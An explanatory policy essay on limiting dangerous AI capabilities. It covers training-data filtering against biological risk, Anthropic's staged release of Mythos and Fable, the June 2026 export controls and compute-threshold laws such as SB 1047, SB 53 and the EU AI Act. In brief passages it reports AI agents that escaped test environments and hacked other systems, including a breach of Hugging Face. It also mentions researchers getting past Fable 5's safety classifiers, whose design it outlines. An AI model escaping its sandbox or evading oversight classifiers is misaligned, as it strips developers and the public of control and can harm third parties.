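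But restoring the lost performance cost less than $80 in computing time, even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Even a hundredfold increase, though, would leave it under $8,000, which many individuals could pay.

Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing a model's weights, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Maiwald and colleagues think society may also have to control who can get the models or the data. They found some support for controlling data. When they removed only some virus families from the training data, the models got worse at those families but stayed about as good at the rest, which suggests that the models could not easily infer one family from another. But most protein data is already public, so such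 controls would mainly protect data that laboratories have yet to collect.

Maiwald and colleagues measured the models' skill at predicting viral proteins. No test yet connects that skill to the risk of an attack, so neither the drop in performance nor the recovery shows how much harm anybody could do with these models.

### Dangerous ability and general ability

Filtering assumes that a developer can lower a model's dangerous ability without lowering its general ability. One reason to doubt this is that scores on many different tests tend to rise together. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of chat models on safety tests, general tests and training compute, and found that many of the safety tests correlated strongly with general ability. The researchers worried mainly that companies could pass off ordinary progress as progress on safety. If scores on a test of hazardous knowledge also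 rise with general ability, models become more dangerous as they become more useful.

Given this strong correlation, a company that trains a more capable model on the usual data should expect it to have more hazardous biology knowledge too. But the correlation doesn't show that the two are inseparable, because larger models are trained on more biology and more of everything else. The filtering experiments tested whether they could be separated, and the *Deep Ignorance* models combined normal general scores with very little hazardous knowledge.

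The size of the correlation also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a group of models, and that hazardous knowledge equals general ability plus an unrelated part with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between them is

$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.89$$

If the researchers compare only the leading models, whose general ability varies by just 3 points, the correlation falls to

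$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{3^2 + 5^2}} \approx 0.51$$

although the abilities are related in exactly the same way as before. A regulator choosing between two leading models could find that they differ a lot in danger and very little in usefulness.

The better evidence for entanglement comes from the filtering experiments. The protein models, which were trained without any viral proteins, still improved at them as they grew, by about a third as much as the unfiltered models did. Roland and colleagues similarly found that larger models trained with GRAM knew more about the removed subjects than smaller ones did, even though they fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size. Filtering seems to slow the growth of a dangerous ability without stopping it, so a filtered model might eventually become as dangerous as an unfiltered model is today.

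### Supplying or working out what is missing

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with 1,000 questions, written by a Claude model, about the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. An additional safeguard, applied after training, stopped them from using the text, but no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

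For a closed model, this weakness can be useful. The company could keep virology papers in a separate database and connect it only for users it trusts, which would be simpler than building modules.

Users can give an open-weight model any documents they like. When O'Brien and the other researchers wrote their paper in 2025, they did not think this added much danger, because anyone who could find the right documents could also read them without a model. O'Brien now thinks this was a mistake. O'Brien already knows how to program but still gets enormous help from AI agents that run experiments around the clock, and an attacker with the right documents might benefit in the same way. O'Brien worries that the paper was too optimistic, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

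A model might also work out the missing knowledge for itself. A commenter on O'Brien's announcement of the original paper argued that a model that has never read about bombs could still design one if asked for a small device that releases a lot of energy very quickly. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove physics and chemistry from the training data, or make the model worse at reasoning in general.

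For some users, a much narrower model might be good enough. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, the British MP Sarah Edwards asked why developers need to train models on "everything in the world", when a public body might want one only for specific tasks. An office that processes parking permits can use a model trained without chemistry, but a company trying to discover drugs would lose much of what makes AI valuable to it.

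The main uncertainty about filtering is how easily a strong model could work out the removed knowledge for itself. The *Deep Ignorance* models were small and could not do original research, so their failure to do this is little evidence that a model capable of such research would also fail. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still rates filtering among the most durable defences available for open models, but it notes that researchers don't yet know which training texts lead to which abilities.

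A commenter on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong argues that filtering will remain useful even if models can work out the missing knowledge. Doing so takes extra computing, and a user trying to help may have to give the model a huge amount of text about viruses. The developer of a closed model could notice that text and step in before the model produced anything dangerous. This is a fair argument, but it depends on the developer reading what users send, which filtering on its own was supposed to make unnecessary.

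Hacking is likely to be the hardest ability to remove by filtering. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely connected as attacking and defending software. A developer can delete manuals on breaking into computers, but Mythos Preview became good at finding software flaws through general progress in programming and reasoning. Removing the programming data as well would leave a model that can't program, which few companies would pay for.

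## Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and Fable

The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview was a by-product of general progress. Anthropic did not remove it, but limited who could use the model. Over the next five months, the company moved from restricted access to a public release with close monitoring. During that period, the US government imposed much stricter restrictions on access for nearly three weeks.

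| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic describes Mythos Preview but gives it only to about 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | The public gets Fable 5, and vetted users get Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The government restricts foreign access, and Anthropic suspends both models worldwide |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
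| 30 June | The government lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 7 August | Anthropic cuts the biology blocks by about 85% |
| 1 September | Anthropic publishes its assessment of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 50 organisations that build or maintain software many others depend on. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good model. There was some reason to hurry, because the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish.

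According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often relies on volunteers. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094 as high or critical. If the unchecked reports are similar, the scan found about 3,900 serious flaws.

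By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. The figure is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced patches. But businesses fixing their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. A shortage of people seems to have limited the open-source projects more than a lack of AI did.

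All these counts come from Anthropic or its partners, and nobody knows how many attacks the repairs prevented. The Firefox result is the clearest benefit because Mozilla also fixed the flaws it found.

In June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. Checking that many applicants individually would take a long time.

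### One model with two levels of access

When Anthropic expanded Glasswing on 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for a general release. A week later it judged its own safeguards strong enough and released Fable 5, without needing anyone outside the company to agree. It had doubled the number of people working on the safeguards during the previous month, and outside testers had spent a long time trying to get past them.

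Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic removed the cybersecurity safeguards from Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners, so a hospital's security team and a student could send the same request to the same underlying model and get different answers.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions explains how the cybersecurity safeguard works. A small program examines the numbers the network computes while processing a conversation and flags traffic that seems related to hacking. A separate language model then examines only the flagged traffic, and the two results together determine whether to block the request. If the request is blocked, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Fable 5 launched with similar classifiers for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic said it would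 tell users whenever the weaker model answered.

Anthropic deliberately makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". Somebody who finds a small weakness in a classifier will probably reach only material inside the margin, which is unlikely to help an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

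Switching to a weaker model harms legitimate users less than refusing to answer. It should therefore raise the fourth ratio in Anderljung and Hazell's formula, the effect on a misuse divided by the effect on a legitimate use. A programmer wrongly flagged by the classifier still gets an answer from Opus and loses only the difference between the two models, while an attacker who needs the stronger model's skill may get no useful help.

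The fallback also sets a fairly precise limit on the hacking the public can do with Fable. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers flagged the hacking tasks so consistently that Fable performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them. On most other subjects, users got the full model.

### From vetting organisations to reading requests

While only about 200 organisations had access, Anthropic could control misuse largely by choosing whom to admit. Once it admitted the public, it had to examine what people asked, so every request to Fable goes through the classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, which means monitoring has expanded from a small group of known organisations to a large part of the world's internet users.

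Because the classifiers alone were not enough, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, a rule that many businesses later resisted. The rule also applied to vetted users and to customers who reached the models through another company's cloud. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it.

Restricting access to a model can be better for privacy than releasing it publicly with safeguards, at least for the people excluded. A student without access to Mythos Preview, for example, had no conversations with it that anyone would need to monitor.

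Anthropic also offers part of the stronger model's ability through Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans a business customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer gets help with defence without direct access to the model, so Anthropic limits what the model is used for as well as who can use it.

### The June export controls

Three days after Fable 5 became public, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

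Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody. If Anthropic had already collected everyone's passport details, Americans could have kept the service. In the 1990s, the 40-bit limit on exported encryption similarly weakened products in the United States.

Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations after two weeks, and Fable 5 returned to the public after 19 days. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the loss of access had also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so most customers could use a less capable one.

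The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the report's one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw.

If these tests are right, switching off Fable 5 kept very little from an attacker who could download Kimi. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it named particular models, so others can check its claim.

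To get the controls lifted and restore the service, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government was concerned that somebody could get past the safeguards and use the models for hacking, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick's letter relied on a law about emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep American products from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. News Times reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. When he withdrew them on 30 June, he cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export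 control, diversion means that a product reaches a forbidden user or is used for a forbidden purpose.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler would not confirm or deny this but said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and pointed to its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that makes such assessments.

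Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. This is hard to reconcile with an emergency shutdown. CAISI may have reached that view only later, or officials may have considered even a small gap unacceptable in a model this capable.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) raises several legal problems with the order. Companies had relied on three opinions that the export control bureau published between 2009 and 2014 for the view that customers' use of software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau did not already have it. The law firm accepts that the worry about foreign military intelligence had some factual basis, given the models' reported abilities, but it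 knows of no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreigner in every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

Members of Congress from both parties complained about the lack of a clear standard. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked what evidence the department had used, what would persuade it to restore access, and whether it had tested other models, including open-weight ones, in the same way. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies.

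Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision, and said the law did not require them to. He did not think more regulation meant more national security. An order President Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary process in which developers can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew what his bureau could do if they did not follow that process.

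By late June another developer had agreed to release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. So the threat of controls may limit access even without formal controls.

The complaint about arbitrariness is convincing, because no developer could have known in advance which weakness would lead to a shutdown. Anthropic wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It supports a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. It has also proposed scoring each weakness by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

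The best argument for what the government did is that it was fast. If the weakness had been serious, months of consultation would have taken too long, and Anthropic was able to withdraw a closed model the same day.

### The cost of false positives

Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. This sounds low, and for a single request the rate was probably much lower. Suppose, for illustration, that a session contains 50 requests and that each has the same independent chance of triggering a block. The chance per request is then at most

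$$1 - 0.95^{1/50} \approx 0.001$$

or about one in a thousand, and some of those requests really were dangerous. In reality the blocks were far from evenly spread. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so a biologist met the safeguards constantly, while an accountant might never have noticed them.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' harmless sessions stopped mid-task. One person joked that the model still would not explain how babies are made.

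Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains the decision. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart, both in vaccine research and in other work. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

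The model's own biological skill is similarly hard to separate from its general ability. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could predict how genetic changes affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. The viruses in the test deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model for this task, yet models of this class did better than specialised protein models. This is good evidence that biological skill is entangled with general ability, although the filtering experiments had given some hope of separating them.

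The August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional researchers could not yet use Fable for biology or drug development. They had to wait for a separate programme with identity checks. That programme had its first participants by September, but according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Mythos 5.1 was still available only to some US organisations.

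The September system card lets us roughly gauge what those researchers were missing by comparing Mythos 5.1, which approved biologists could use, with Opus 5, which everyone else got.

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Designing new protein sequences | 46.0% | 42.4% |
| Organic chemistry | 69.2% | 65.7% |
| Extending a published protocol | 77.2% | 80.0% |
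| Data problems that human experts could not solve | 44.1% | 51.8% |

Opus 5 was only slightly worse on some tests and better on others, so many biologists may have lost less than the complaints suggest. But if the two models are this close, sending a malicious user to Opus 5 may also protect less than it seems to. These tests measure ordinary research, so they can't show how far apart the models are on the work Anthropic fears.

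They may also miss some of what researchers lost. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design proteins that attach to 12 targets in the body, an early step in developing many drugs. Outside laboratories found that nearly half the designs worked, compared with a usual rate of 10% to 15%. Anthropic did not give a figure for Opus 5 on that task.

### The cost in software

Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, including physics simulations, mathematical proofs and computational biology. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two models have identical weights, so the safeguards are the most likely cause of the gap, although few of these tasks appear to involve hacking or weapons work. The difference is about two standard errors, so it could also be partly due to chance.

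It is possible to express that gap as a delay. Mythos scored 45% in its June version and 61% in September's, twelve weeks later. If the score had risen steadily, the safeguards would have set Fable's users back by

$$\frac{60.9 - 55.8}{61 - 45} \times 12 \text{ weeks} \approx 4 \text{ weeks}$$

This comparison is rough because scores jump when a company releases a new model. But even with its safeguards, Fable 5.1 did a little better than Opus 5, which scored 52.3%. Most programmers were better off with a restricted Fable than without it.

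Anthropic also relaxed the cybersecurity safeguards in September. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for flaws, but it is not allowed to write exploits or search compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to have than the source code. The company expected the safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding product.

Its tests support drawing the line between finding flaws and exploiting them. In one test, the models had to find a flaw in open-source software and then exploit it. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 both found flaws in about 79% of attempts, but Mythos 5.1 took full control of a program 17 times and Opus 5 only 4 times. The two skills are therefore at least partly separable, and for these two models, a limit on exploitation hinders defenders less than a limit on finding flaws would.

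### Open-weight models and distillation

The benefits of restricting Mythos last only until someone else releases an equally capable model without safeguards. In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027.

Anthropic's cheaper models were already catching up with Mythos. In a test of turning known Firefox flaws into working exploits, Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts with its safeguards off. In a similar experiment a few months earlier, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos 5.1 was still well ahead, with 245 successes. But a ceiling set at the level of "the model below Mythos" would have become much less strict over the summer.

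Open-weight models matter more. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to estimate that the best one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity alone.

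If Epoch's gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its hacking ability between early October and early November 2026. The actual date could differ, since a gap measured across several models need not hold for one of them, but the estimate gives a sense of how much time defenders had. Six months is longer than the 90 days usually allowed for fixing a flaw before it is made public, and long enough to make good use of a model like Mythos. It is not very long for volunteers who by late May had patched 14% of the serious flaws reported to them.

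The gap also depends on distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer's model can gain some of the stronger model's ability this way, at much lower cost than developing it independently. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that it has found large attempts to copy Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries.

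Outsiders cannot easily distil a model that only 50 organisations can use, so limiting access can slow down rivals. A public release gives them a chance to distil it. Anthropic responded by monitoring for distillation and sending suspected requests to Opus 4.8. It later made it harder for new accounts to collect Claude's reasoning along with its answers.

The classifiers offer some extra protection against distillation, because a distiller who asks Fable about hacking mostly gets the weaker model's answers. But since Mythos's hacking ability came from its general skill, a model trained only on Fable's harmless programming answers might still gain some of that ability. Anthropic does not show how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation, and neither do Raschka's and Epoch's estimates, so it is unclear how much longer the gap would be if companies could stop distillation.

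Anthropic can restrict only its own models. If another developer published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, attackers could use it, while biologists using Fable would still have their questions sent to Opus.

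## California's vetoed AI bill and the compute thresholds in later laws

Anthropic's restrictions applied only to its own models, but a law can apply to every large developer. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered every large developer in the state. The debate over the bill was about whether governments should regulate how companies develop AI models or only how people use them.

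### What SB 1047 required

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (AGORA, 2024) applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if the computing cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. It also applied to anyone who retrained such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. No known model had passed 10^26 when the legislature voted.

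Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year.

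The bill's compute threshold did not limit the size of the models a company could train, but the bill prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The $100 million test would have made the threshold rise as computing got cheaper. Suppose, for illustration, that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10^26 operations then costs

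$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \times 2 \approx 139 \text{ million dollars}$$

If the rent halves, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill no longer applies. A developer would have to use about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. Officials had to keep raising the limit on computer exports in the 1990s, but this threshold would have risen automatically as computing got cheaper. That would have kept small companies exempt, but it would eventually also have exempted models as capable as those the bill first covered.

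The bill would have required only fairly narrow monitoring. The state would have monitored a few developers, and companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who might train a model covered by the bill. It would not have required anyone to read users' conversations, although a developer might have chosen to do so as one of its safeguards.

### Supporters and opponents

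State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, stressed that the cost tests would exempt most small startups. OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz criticised the bill and had lobbyists working on it, according to Ghaffary (2024). Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, supported it. After the legislature amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

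Supporters thought the duties were modest. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger thezvi said they mostly amounted to having a policy, telling the state what it was and following it. A California State Assembly committee pointed out in its analysis that companies already claimed to do similar risk assessments.

Open-weight developers worried about the shutdown rule because they cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. The committee replied that the rule covered only models under the developer's control. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, an explainer on an earlier version of the bill, states that companies could still publish a model's weights if tests reasonably showed that the model lacked highly hazardous abilities.

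That condition could have worked as a ceiling on open-weight models, set by danger instead of compute. The bill required developers to consider what a model could do after other people had modified it, and users can easily remove an open-weight model's safeguards. A company might therefore have been allowed to sell access to a very capable model but not to publish its weights.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

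In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, so a large model would have to meet strict standards even for basic tasks.

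Newsom was right that small models can be dangerous, as the drug discovery program MegaSyn had shown, but that is a reason to regulate more models. His point about context applies better to some dangers than to others. A regulator can identify a hospital that uses AI to choose treatments and set rules for it in advance, but someone who wants help with a nerve agent may be using an ordinary chatbot at home.

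Newsom also did not want to leave AI development unregulated. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a law with the same 10^26 threshold.

### The case for regulating use

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep learning team, opposed SB 1047, arguing that safety depends on the application, not the technology. An electric motor, for example, can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng thinks the law should regulate the bomb and leave the motor's manufacturer alone.

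In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, giving institutions time to adapt. They also think a model is a poor place to put defences against misuse, because it lacks context. A model that writes a persuasive email may lack the information to tell marketing from fraud. An email provider has more context because it can see who sends the message, how many people receive it and where its links lead.

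Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments can stop capable models from spreading, particularly as models of a given capability become cheaper to train. Trying to could leave AI in the hands of a few companies, and a flaw in one company's model could then affect a large part of society. They prefer resilience, their term for much the same defences that Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. They do support rules that produce better evidence, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

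Regulators can oversee some uses of AI without watching users. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans does so openly, so a regulator can audit its decisions without reading anybody's private chats. The kind of monitoring that AI companies do is necessary only when people hide what they are doing.

### The reply

People who plan mass harm hide it, and rules on use work worst against them. The law already forbids releasing a deadly virus, but an attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. Suing the developer afterwards would not help much either, because no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic and some harms cannot be undone.

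*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons to regulate models before release. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is available, and its abilities can spread quickly to other people. Open-weight models are the clearest case, because the last practical chance to regulate one is before its developer publishes it.

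Developing a model can also cause harm without any customer using it. In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agent used an unreleased model and that OpenAI was testing its hacking ability at the time. Rules for customers would not have covered this incident.

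The argument for regulating only use is therefore convincing for fraud, unfair lending and other harms that courts can usually put right. It is much weaker for a pandemic, unless defences such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders prove reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that society will have time to adapt also looks less realistic after 2026, when open-source maintainers struggled to keep up with the flaws Anthropic reported to them.

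### The thresholds that became law

Three laws use training compute to select models for extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act was already in force when California's legislature passed SB 1047, and the other two, both state laws, came after the veto. None of the three bans training above its threshold.

| Law | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25 FLOP | Duties to notify officials, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents | Yes, for an individual model |
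| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Duties to publish safety information and report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10^26 FLOP | Duties similar to California's | No |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold poses "systemic risk", meaning that the model's failures or misuse could affect the whole EU market. The provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which partly answers Newsom's objection about small models. The EU AI Act also forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets stricter rules for others, such as hiring.

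The EU AI Act's duties on developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web (August 2026). On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, even a law with duties on developers could leave some of the dangers of development unregulated.

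California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

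SB 53 omits SB 1047's prohibition on risky releases. The California State Assembly, analysing a 2025 draft, noted that the bill also did not require developers to be able to shut down their models. SB 53 did not require outside audits either, but in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI systems.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law, and the amendments dropped this prohibition. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

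These laws preserve most of AI's benefits, because a company can still release a powerful model after completing the required work. They also do little to protect the public from a developer that describes a danger accurately and releases the model anyway. Only the EU can intervene directly at that point.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, defends using compute to decide which models need further scrutiny. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, measuring it costs little, and outsiders can check it to some extent. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. But Heim and Koessler do not think compute should determine which precautions a company has to take. They think regulators need evidence about the particular model for that, such as test results for dangerous abilities.

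Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, is more sceptical. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. She gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out seven months earlier.

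The number of weights exaggerates the difference in compute, because the smaller model trained on more text. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the approximate totals are

$$\text{Falcon: } 6 \times (1.8 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{24}$$

$$\text{Llama: } 6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 7.2 \times 10^{23}$$

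Llama therefore used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Hooker's point still holds, though both models are well below even the EU threshold. She recommends adjusting thresholds as the technology changes and measuring risk by more than compute.

Gains at inference are a further problem. Suppose a model finds a working exploit in 10% of its attempts and software can check whether each one works. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

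$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

The user has raised the success rate from 10% to 88% without adding to the model's training compute. Longer reasoning on a single attempt can also improve the result. The effect is greatest in fields such as software, where answers are easy to check, and smaller in biology.

These errors matter less for a filter than they would for a ceiling. If a large model turns out to be harmless, its developer has lost some time on tests and paperwork, whereas a ban on training the model would have deprived users of it. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious error. The EU's power to add individual models is a sensible precaution against this, though officials would still have to find out about the model in time.

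### Bills to block releases

After the June export controls and the Hugging Face breach, members of Congress considered giving the federal government clearer powers. By the end of November 2026, none of their proposals had become law.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers would also have a "duty of care" to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The draft would override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate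 Commerce Committee, said any committee work on the bill would have to wait until after the November election.

Anthropic offered Congress its own draft bill, which became public in October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

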